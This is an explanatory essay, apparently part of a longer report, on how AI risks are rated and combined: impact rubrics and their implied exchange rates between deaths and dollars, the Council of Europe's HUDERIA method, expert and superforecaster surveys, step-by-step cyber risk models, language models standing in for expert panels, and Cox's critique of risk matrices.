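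Other comments showed that the rubric doesn't say whether to count gross or net harm. If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI, the gross loss is $10 million, or level 3, however much everyone else gains from cheap illustrations. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lose a year's work, the gross loss is $100 billion, or level 5. The expert who raised these cases thought the second could happen even in a future that goes well. Another expert described formulas that overestimate kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. A rater could count all the resulting deaths, or only those beyond what the most plausible alternative test would have caused. Two experts who agree on the facts could therefore give ratings that differ by a level or more.

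### Deaths, dollars and dictatorship

Putting deaths and dollars in the same row of an impact table sets an exchange rate between them, even if unintentionally. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. The top of level 4 is a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. At the bottom of level 5, the rate is $100,000 per death.

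Under the rubric, a death therefore counts for 10 to 100 times less in a huge disaster than in a small one. It's hard to think of a moral view that would support this, and it seems unintended. Raising the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion was an improvement by this measure, but raising it to $1 trillion would have kept the rate at $1 million per death throughout.

The physical column is ambiguous about nonfatal injuries. An accident that blinds 10,000 people and kills nobody matches "no loss of life" at level 2, but it could also count as "mass casualties" at level 4.

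Intangible harms are even harder to equate with deaths, because there is no exchange rate to calculate. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and their rubric implies an answer between 1 and 99. They give the top level as an example of anchors that may not match. It includes both more than 1 million deaths and authoritarian lock-in, which they suggest might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. That figure might seem too high to someone who thinks mainly of the people alive today, and too low to someone who counts every future generation under the regime.

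The mismatches are arguably worse in the lower rows. An authoritarian takeover is rated level 4, the same as a loss of $100 million, which a single corporate fraud can cause. Election interference is rated "minor", the same as a loss of $10,000.

Saeri and colleagues say some imprecision is unavoidable when one scale has to cover 24 kinds of risk. They think fixing the anchors would take a separate study in which experts try to agree on a severity scale over several rounds. Such a study would probably remove the oddest pairings, but it couldn't settle whether a permanent dictatorship is worse than a million deaths, because that is a question of values and AI experts have no special authority on it. A government that adopts a rubric like this one should treat the rows as political choices and publish them as such.

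Until the anchors match better across types of harm, a table can reduce the problem by recording which column produced each rating, such as "4 (privacy)" or "4 (physical harm)". These may be very different harms, and a reader who disagrees with how the rubric equates them can then adjust the ratings.

### What a "5" means elsewhere

Impact rubrics differ even more than the columns of risk tables do. Gipiškis and colleagues illustrate the risk matrix with a five-level severity scale that runs from a mild inconvenience to the user at the lowest level to a fatality, or more than $10 million in financial damage, at level 5.

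| Harm | Example in Gipiškis and colleagues | Rubric in Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 5 | 3 |
| $20 million loss | 5 | 3 |
| 5,000 deaths | 5 | 4 |
| 2 million deaths | 5 | 5 |

Each scale suits its purpose. A company about to release a chatbot has good reason to treat one death as the worst outcome on its list, since any death should stop the release. A study that compares risks to the whole world can't do that, because nearly every risk would be rated level 5 and the ratings wouldn't show which risks are worse.

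A "5" means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from. If an official copied the company's 5 into a national table built on the MIT-led rubric, a single death would get the same rating as a million deaths. The word "catastrophic" has the same problem. Saeri and colleagues use it for 1 million deaths or more, while a forecasting tournament they discuss set its threshold at 800 million. They note that this makes the two sets of probabilities difficult to compare.

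### Harm to human rights

Another approach is to ask several questions about each harm before giving it a level. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) does this for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, offers HUDERIA as voluntary guidance for governments and companies that develop or use AI systems. HUDERIA treats probability separately from severity, which it divides into three parts.

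*Scale* is how serious the harm is for those who suffer it. The guidance notes that some documents call this gravity, which is a clearer word here. *Scope* covers how many people the harm affects, how vulnerable they are and how long the harm lasts. *Reversibility* is how fully those harmed can return to their earlier situation, or an equivalent one, and how much effort that takes.

Under the guidance, assessors rating gravity should also consider who would suffer most, since the same mistake can hurt one person far more than another. For scope, they should consider exposure, the proportion of each group that the system harms, because a harm can be rare overall but common in one group. For example, if a system harms 12 of a million benefit claimants, and all 12 are among the 15 who use a screen reader, exposure in that group is 80%. Assessors should also look for cumulative effects, such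 as several agencies using similar systems that turn away the same people. Reversibility varies too, because people with less money or support often find it harder to recover.

Suppose the social security chatbot could cause either of two harms. In the first, 40,000 people get a payment two weeks late and pay about $20 each in overdraft fees. In the second, 12 people lose $6,000 each in payments over several months and are evicted. The total losses are $800,000 and $72,000, so both harms are level 2 in the financial column of the MIT-led rubric. Its human rights column doesn't separate them well either. Level 1 in that column stops at minor inconveniences and level 2 requires restrictions that affect thousands of people, so a grave violation of 12 people's rights has no level, much like the $50 billion loss.

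HUDERIA's questions bring out the difference. These ratings, from 1 to 4, are invented.

| | 40,000 late payments | 12 evictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 2 | 4 |
| Scope | 4 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversing the harm | 2 | 3 |

A risk matrix needs a single impact rating, but the Council of Europe prescribes no formula for combining three ratings into one. It lets authorities and project teams choose a calculation, a matrix or a set of rules, and suggests that the method account for both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many.

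The choice can change which harm ranks first. Adding the ratings gives 8 for both harms. Multiplying them gives 16 for the late payments and 12 for the evictions. Ranking by gravity first, and using the other two ratings only to break ties, puts the evictions ahead. This last rule seems the most defensible for harm to rights, because under the other two, many small annoyances can outweigh the loss of someone's home. It would be a poor rule for harm to democracy, where the Council of Europe puts more weight on wide and long-lasting effects.

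HUDERIA is therefore better for examining one system than for comparing many. Two agencies could both follow it faithfully and produce impact ratings that aren't comparable. If an agency keeps the three ratings in the table next to the combined one, readers can at least see how it reached the combined rating.

### Ranks or amounts

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue for purely ordinal levels, which record only that one harm is worse than another, because exact severity scores are often arbitrary. They cite research showing that editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, often gave the same incident different severity ratings because information was missing. Another study they cite found that people disagree about whether nearly identical posts are hate speech or merely offensive. If raters can't agree on a number, a method that needs only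 the order of harms makes fewer unjustified assumptions and is less sensitive to the raters' errors.

In their own method, Vei and colleagues take incidents from a public repository, rank the harms by severity, and calculate how strongly each type of harm is concentrated at particular levels. They use a variant of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need the most urgent attention. They report that the order of the harm types stayed stable when they changed the severity ordering or added errors to the ratings.

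Ranking impacts is a reasonable way to handle noisy data, and for an insult or a loss of trust there may be no amount to record. The main objection is that ranks hide orders of magnitude. In the MIT-led rubric, each financial level up to level 4 starts 100 times higher than the one below, and level 5 for physical harm ranges from a million deaths to 8 billion.

If one kind of AI failure has ten incidents at level 3 for financial loss, and another has nine at level 2 and one at level 5, the first looks worse because its average rank is 3 and the second's is 2.3. Yet the first kind's total loss is at most $1 billion, while the second's is at least $100 billion.

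The example applies fairly directly to *AI Harmonics*. Vei and colleagues check their metric against the Criticality Index, a cyber security measure based on average ranks, and explain that on ordinal data each is a linear transformation of the other. Their metric therefore shares the weakness of any average of ordinal ratings. They also accept that actual severity figures, where they exist, give a more detailed picture than ranks, and their method can use them.

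Raters who use ordinal levels also have to compare unlike harms. They must decide whether a dictatorship or a million deaths is worse, though not by how much.

A table can include both a rank and an amount. A rater who has an estimate can write "level 5 (financial, $150–300 billion)", so readers can sort by rank and still see the size of the loss. Where there is only a rank, as with most harm to democracy or trust, the cell should include the wording of the anchor as well as the number.

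## Who supplies the ratings

Two people using the same likelihood scale and impact rubric can still rate a risk differently if one counts past incidents and the other asks a panel of experts. Ratings can also come from forecasters with a good track record, from calculations that break a harm into steps, and from language models. Each source has its own typical errors, so a reader needs to know which one produced a rating.

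### Counting past incidents

For a common harm, the obvious source for a likelihood rating is data on past cases. If an agency checks a random sample of 2,000 chatbot conversations and finds 6 wrong answers about payments, it can estimate the error rate at 0.3%. Calculating a base rate like this requires both the number of errors found and the number of conversations checked.

Public incident databases include an unknown share of the incidents that occur, and they usually don't record how many people use the technology involved. Suppose a database lists 40 frauds with cloned voices in one year and 80 in the next. The number of frauds may have doubled, or there may have been 400 in both years, with journalists covering 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second. If there were 400 in both years and three times as many people were using voice cloning in the second, the rate of fraud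 per user fell by two-thirds.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes several problems with the available data on cyber attacks. Attackers publish very little, and mostly about attacks that succeeded. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can only report attacks they have noticed. The data therefore leave out most failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate. Published figures for the same statistic also differ widely, and those more than a year old may be out of date.

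A record with no incidents can be informative if it covers enough cases. When an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An agency that checks 3,000 conversations and finds no errors can be fairly sure that the error rate is below 0.1%. But we can learn almost nothing about the probability of an AI catastrophe from five years without one. Even if the probability were 45% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in five years.

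Incident counts are still useful as a minimum. Thirty confirmed cases in a year show that a harm is not "rare", however many others went unreported.

### The MIT-led panel

When data are scarce, people usually ask experts for ratings. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. This lets them learn from each other's arguments without deferring to whoever is most senior.

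MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study with 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. They included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors, government policymakers and risk managers from large companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

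Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. As a result, 163 experts rated lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, each expert spread 100 points over the five impact levels, which gives both a probability of catastrophe and a mean severity. If an expert gives 10 points to "negligible", 20 to "minor", 30 to "substantial", 25 to "severe" and 15 to "catastrophic", that expert's probability of catastrophe is 15% and the mean severity is 3.15 (0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5).

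The experts spread their points once for each of two scenarios. The "business as usual" scenario assumes that governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no new safeguards specific to AI. The "pragmatic mitigations" scenario assumes that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

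| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval | With mitigations | Experts with relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 80 |
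| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | At least 5% | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident, for example by deception or weapons design. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With mitigations, five did: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralization, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 stayed at 5% or more. Mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

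### What the 21.5% means

The figure for dangerous capabilities is the average number of points experts gave to "catastrophic". MIT's *Severity & Concern*, a page of charts from the study, instead describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". These measures differ because an average of about 20% could mean that everyone gave 20 points, or that one expert in five gave 100 and the rest gave none.

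Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. The intervals show how much an average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole panel might be from the truth.

The 10% line is only a reference level for comparing the risks. The estimate for false information is above it, but the interval extends down to 8.9%, so the count of 18 risks above the line is somewhat uncertain. The paper still relies on the line in its discussion, where it says many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The frameworks it cites are for dam safety, and applying their limits to AI assumes that the experts' beliefs are roughly accurate, which the study can't establish.

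Readers also can't combine the probabilities as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

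Who took part may matter more than any of this. The team could track responses to 826 invitations, and 163 of the people invited (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to take such a survey, and participants selected themselves again by choosing which risks to rate. Someone who has spent years on AI-enabled weapons may know the subject best and also be unusually worried about it.

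In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked the three that concerned them most, which gives some idea of how much the choice of raters matters. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, which fits the severity ratings. But overreliance on AI came 8th by concern and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find some risks outside their own field more striking, or may worry about harms that the impact rubric misses.

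The comparison between the two scenarios is less reliable than it looks because the researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short. One expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing law, so a government can't use the drop from 21.5% to 12% to predict what any particular policy would achieve.

### Crowding in the middle

The five means in the table lie between 3.44 and 3.49, and Saeri and colleagues report that the median scores for expected harm cluster around "substantial", the middle level. The raters may have avoided the ends of the scale, a habit mentioned earlier, but averages can also fall near the middle when individual ratings are far from it. If one expert is certain that a risk is negligible and another is certain that it is catastrophic, their average is 3. The experts did disagree most about how many points to give to catastrophe.

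A mean severity of 3 can also come from an expert who has no idea and puts 20 points on each of the five levels. That expert's probability of catastrophe is 20%, uncomfortably close to the panel's highest figures. Psychologists have found that people who are unsure tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories a form offers, an effect they call *partition dependence*. If the form had split "negligible" into three levels and merged "severe" with "catastrophic", the same experts might have given very different ratings.

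It isn't clear how much of the 21.5% comes from this effect. Researchers could find out by giving half the panel in the next study a form with different levels, which would add little to the cost.

The panel's other ratings suggest that a middle rating often hides disagreement. The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk. They reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the scale itself, because raters who would go above the top level have to stop there. A middle rating from a panel should therefore be reported with the spread of answers, because agreement that a risk is moderate calls for a different decision than disagreement about how serious it is.

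### Experts and forecasters

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because a generalist would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge the drawback that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events in many fields.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, compared superforecasters with experts in a 2022 tournament. According to a summary by Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and the rules rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. The tournament's threshold of 800 million deaths represents at least 10% of the world's population dying within five years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

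The newest results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year. It asked about a catastrophe of the same size under slow and rapid AI progress, and about a much smaller event.

| Harm from AI | Period | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or an equivalent harm, from dangerous capabilities (MIT-led study) | 2025–2030 | 21.5% | – |
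| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (2026 survey) | By the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies (2022 tournament) | By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies, slow AI progress (2026 survey) | By 2030 | 0.08% | – |
| Over 10% of humanity dies, rapid AI progress (2026 survey) | By 2030 | 1% | – |

Differences in the questions could explain most of why the MIT-led panel appears far more pessimistic than the forecasters. An event that costs $100 billion and kills nobody counts as a catastrophe in the first row but not in the last three.

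The second row has the same financial threshold as the MIT-led study, and its figures are much closer. In the 2026 survey, both groups gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives very roughly 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so superforecasters don't always give lower estimates than experts. These figures don't confirm the 21.5%, since 50 deaths is a far lower bar than a million and the survey covered all of AI instead of one risk.

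The MIT-led study reports means, while the institute reports medians. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 5.1%. Dividing 100 points among five boxes also makes tiny probabilities awkward to express, because an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% has to assign it a hundredth of a point.

Some of the disagreement is real, however. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their medians differed by a factor of 35. On the UK Register's bands, the experts' median would fall in level 2 and the superforecasters' in level 1.

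Discussion doesn't seem to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much after long discussions.

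The track record doesn't settle which group is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the 2022 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This is some evidence against trusting superforecasters automatically, but it reveals little about accuracy on catastrophes, because forecasts of 0.35% and 0.01% both look almost perfect if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't yet know how best to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

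Forecasters may be more useful for showing what a rating depends on. In the 2026 survey, the median expert's probability for 2030 is about twelve times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, and for 2050 and 2100 it is five times higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* similarly asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how this would change if language models passed certain tests. The experts predicted a substantial increase. If a model later passes those tests, a risk manager has a reason to change the rating and an estimate of how much to change it.

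### Breaking a harm into steps

Instead of asking for the probability of a whole disaster, one can ask about each step that leads to it. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has done this for nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its calculations, which Murray and colleagues describe, combine four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

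Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI increases each of these four numbers by 25%, the expected loss rises to $122 million a year, because the increases multiply together (1.25⁴ ≈ 2.44).

A successful attack takes several steps, such as getting into a network, gaining more access and encrypting the files. The attacker must complete all of them, so the probability of success is the product of each step's probability, given that the previous step succeeded. Five steps at 80% each give a 33% chance of success overall. If AI raises each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to 59%.

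SaferAI first used case studies and security data from the past few years to estimate each factor for a world where attackers get no real benefit from AI. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a particular task from a cyber security benchmark. Harder tasks stood for more capable systems, so people could estimate the effects of AI systems that didn't exist yet. However, skill at a benchmark is only a rough guide to success in crime.

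This method needs a lot of expert time. For one attack, ransomware against small companies, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five capability levels, giving a best guess, a plausible range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates. They did this in two rounds with a discussion in between. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. One gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer at every capability level, which suggests that even specialists lose track of such a long questionnaire.

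The main benefit is that people can see where they disagree. Two experts who rate a ransomware risk 2 and 4 may find that they agree on everything except the number of attackers. But the result leaves out anything that isn't in the formula. SaferAI did not model defenders' responses or entirely new kinds of attack, and it assumed that attackers could get round a model's safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

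Nuclear engineers have used similar methods since the 1970s, but AI is harder to assess with them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts tried to work out what AI risk modeling still lacks. A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways, and engineers can list most of them in advance. A general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can make errors that look like good answers, so nobody can write a complete list.

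The EU Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. They compare SaferAI's approach with a proposal to set risk thresholds using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each depends on those before it. Neither is ready for routine use, and both need experts to supply well-calibrated numbers for many of the links. The paper covers catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control but not job losses or biased algorithms, so a table that includes those needs another source for their ratings.

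### Language models in place of experts

Nine experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine attacks SaferAI assessed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, supplied the estimates for the other eight. SaferAI prompted it to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and a human expert then looked for implausible values.

In the ransomware study, both the experts and the language model estimated the factors. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because the quantities are multiplied together, estimating all three 50% lower would make the expected loss one-eighth as large. In some cases, the experts' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk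 were more than ten times the model's.

The lower estimates aren't necessarily wrong, since nobody knows the true values. But some of the language model's answers were inconsistent. It sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system, even though the instructions said that system could do everything the weaker one could.

It also gave ranges that were too narrow, and this can distort a result without changing any best guess. For quantities, SaferAI's calculation uses the formula

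mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $49.5 million, the mean is $9 million. If a rater lowers only the top of the range, to $4.5 million, the mean falls to $1.5 million. Murray and colleagues think an effect like this helps explain why giving criminals or spies the best AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine attacks. Their other explanation is that the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers.

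SaferAI tested the method before relying on it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists four checks: whether the language model could estimate how hard a benchmark task was, whether its risk estimates rose with difficulty, whether they changed sensibly with stronger attackers or better defences, and how they compared with estimates from human groups. These checks can catch a bad rater, but passing them all doesn't show that the numbers are right.

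Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, went further and included questions with known answers. (Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI report.) They hid an AI agent's score on a cyber security benchmark, showed a panel of simulated experts the other agents' scores, and asked for the missing one. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. The accuracy largely disappeared when the researchers concealed the names of the agents and the benchmark, so the models were using prior information about the systems as well as the pattern in the scores. Still, predicting a test score from similar scores is much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up a new tool.

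The models' uncertainty ranges were poor here as well, containing the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Anyone who puts a language model's best guess in a risk table should be wary of also using its margin of error.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier study, two groups of security experts had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with AI help. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first group by 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. How well a language model agrees with experts therefore depends on which experts and which model are compared. The personas mattered less than the choice of model. Before any discussion, the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points, while two personas on the same model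 differed by 2.4, so five personas on one model are closer to one rater than to five.

One disagreement came from how the question was worded. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with simulated experts, their panels gave ransom estimates below even the no-AI baseline. The information sheet said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, although the question was about those who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Repeating a human panel to fix one sentence would have taken weeks, and being able to rerun a study quickly seems to be the strongest argument for using language models.

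All these tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results also don't apply to every kind of rating, because the simulated panels had a detailed briefing and a precisely defined quantity to estimate, and a row labeled only "loss of control" provides neither.

Language models can also rate harm that has already happened. Mylius uses one to grade incident reports on the severity scale mentioned earlier, which makes it practical to grade a whole database. This is easier than forecasting, and a person can check any grade by reading the same report. But if a report doesn't say how many people lost money, the model can't supply that number, and grading every incident in a database doesn't account for those that nobody reported.

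## Combining likelihood and impact into one score

Likelihood and impact ratings alone don't put risks in order, because one risk may be likely but mild and another unlikely but terrible. Most tables are ordered by multiplying the two ranks, looking up the pair in a coloured grid, or calculating an expected loss. These methods can put the same two risks in opposite orders.

### Multiply, look up or calculate

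The simplest way to combine the two ratings is to multiply them. BSO (2026), which provides support services to the health system in Northern Ireland, multiplies a consequence rank from 1 to 5 by a likelihood rank from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 to 3 are low, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. The table's 25 cells contain only 14 different scores, so very different risks can tie. For example, a "rare" catastrophe and an "almost certain" but negligible harm both score 5, so both are rated moderate.

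A lookup grid, such as the Australian matrix, needs no arithmetic. The clinical safety matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* has numbers from 1 to 5 in its cells, but they aren't likelihood multiplied by impact. The highest likelihood scores 3 for minor harm and 5 for catastrophic harm, whereas multiplication would give 5 and 25. A grid's designer can assign any priority to any cell, and so can be stricter about grave harms.

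An expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss in real units, so a 20% chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $200,000. This figure has a clear meaning, the average loss if the same situation occurred many times. A matrix can also show expected losses. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows a cell to contain a word, a score, or a rate of harm such as £45,000 per year. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact.

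*Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) lists several other formulas for medical AI, including a plain average of likelihood and severity and a quadratic formula that gives severity more weight. Choosing between them requires a value judgement about how much severity should count, which readers can easily miss when looking at a formula.

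### Why ranks can't be multiplied

Renumbering the levels of an ordinal scale can change a product of ranks, just as it can change an average. Suppose one risk has likelihood 5 and impact 3, and another has likelihood 1 and impact 4. Their scores are 15 and 4. If we renumber the impact levels from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 3, 20, 50, the scores become 15 and 20, and the second risk now comes first even though we have no new information about either risk.

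Krisper, whose paper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "moderate". Replacing the words with 3 and 2 makes the multiplication look valid, but the resulting 6 has no meaning. The problem is worse if a scale starts at zero, because a single zero makes the combined score zero, however extreme the other rating is.

AI safety tests have a similar weakness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that benchmarks often grade harm from 1 to 5 or from A to F without justifying why the grades can be treated as quantities. The paper also gives an example in which multiplication is valid. If a model refuses 97.8% of requests about self-harm, and such requests make up 0.05% of real use, then about 1 in 90,000 uses is a self-harm request that the model fails to refuse (0.022 × 0.0005). Both numbers are proportions,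 so their product is too. Multiplying that product by a severity grade of "4" would give a number with no unit.

### A $2 million risk and a $5 billion risk

Suppose a government department faces two risks over the next five years. Risk A is a 95% chance of losing $2 million. Risk B is an 8% chance of losing $5 billion. A has an impact rating of 3 and B a rating of 4 on the MIT-led rubric's financial scale. Their likelihood ranks depend on whether the department uses the bands from Jackson's business template or the National Risk Register.

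| Rule | Risk A | Risk B, template's bands | Risk B, Register's bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood × impact | 5 × 3 = 15 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| BSO's grade for that score | Extreme | Moderate | Extreme |
| Australian matrix | High | Medium | High |
| Expected loss | $1.9 million | $400 million | $400 million |

B's expected loss is about 210 times A's, but with the template's bands, A's score is almost four times B's. This is because the template puts 8% in the same likelihood band as one in a million, and a 2,500-fold difference in loss raises the impact rank by only one.

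With the Register's bands the order reverses, and B scores 16 to A's 15, but this is mostly luck. If B's probability were 4% instead of 8%, its likelihood rank would drop to 3 and its score to 12, below A's, although its expected loss would still be over 100 times larger than A's. With the same bands, the Australian grid rates A and B equally, which at least doesn't put them in the wrong order.

The department should care about more than expected loss. A is predictable enough to budget for. B will probably never happen but could ruin the department if it did, so a decision-maker who wants to avoid ruin may rank B ahead of A by even more than 210 to 1.

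### Cox's case against matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked how well a matrix's colour-coded ratings can agree with the product of probability and loss. In a simple example, both axes run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, giving two rows and two columns. A risk is high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise.

The first result is *poor resolution*, meaning that the colours can rank only a small share of pairs of risks reliably. If one risk is high and the other is low, the colours always rank them correctly, because a high risk is at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a low risk is at most 0.25. Two risks drawn at random from anywhere in the grid have a 2 × ¼ × ¼, or 12.5%, chance of being such a pair. Every other pair either shares a colour or includes a medium risk, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Cox says that typical matrices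 may rank fewer than 10% of random pairs correctly and unambiguously. For the Australian matrix, the share would be about 15% if its bands were equally wide. Real risks aren't scattered evenly over the grid, so the share in practice depends on which risks are being ranked.

Matrices also rank some risks in the wrong order. In the same grid, a risk with likelihood 0.6 and impact 0.1 is rated medium, while one with likelihood 0.4 and impact 0.4 is rated low. Their products are 0.06 and 0.16, so the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

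Krisper retells an example from Cox's paper that uses an American military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably count as "frequent", so the fault with the larger spill gets the higher rating. But the first fault spills a total of 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

Better colouring can remove the worst errors but not all of them, as the Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains. All points with the same risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, probability × impact = constant. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow the curve, and it has to cut through cells.

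Cox's minimum requirement, *weak consistency*, is that every red (high) risk should exceed every green (low) risk. Red and green cells can never share an edge, because the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, making some green risks larger than some red ones. Red also can't appear in the bottom row or the left column, since every cell there includes risks close to zero. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

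Cox adds two more requirements. *Betweenness* means a small rise in both likelihood and impact shouldn't take a risk straight from green to red. *Consistent colouring* means equal risks should get the same colour, as far as the grid allows. For a 3×3 matrix with three colours, only one design meets all the requirements: green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow everywhere else. A 4×4 matrix also has only one such design, with four red cells in the corner.

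If we divide both axes into five equal bands, the Australian matrix meets the minimum requirement, because every "high" cell has a risk of at least 0.16 and every "low" cell has a risk of at most 0.16. But it breaks consistent colouring, because it rates "likely" and "moderate" together as medium and "possible" and "major" together as high, although both cells cover risks from 0.24 to 0.48. Cox's rules would also make the whole "rare" column green (low), whereas the Australian matrix never rates a major or severe harm as low.

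This looks deliberate, and it is reasonable. An agency may care more about severity than likelihood, and may not want a potential disaster to escape scrutiny because one official rated its likelihood "rare". Cox's requirements test whether a matrix agrees with expected loss, but they can't show that an agency ought to minimise expected loss.

### When a coin toss does better

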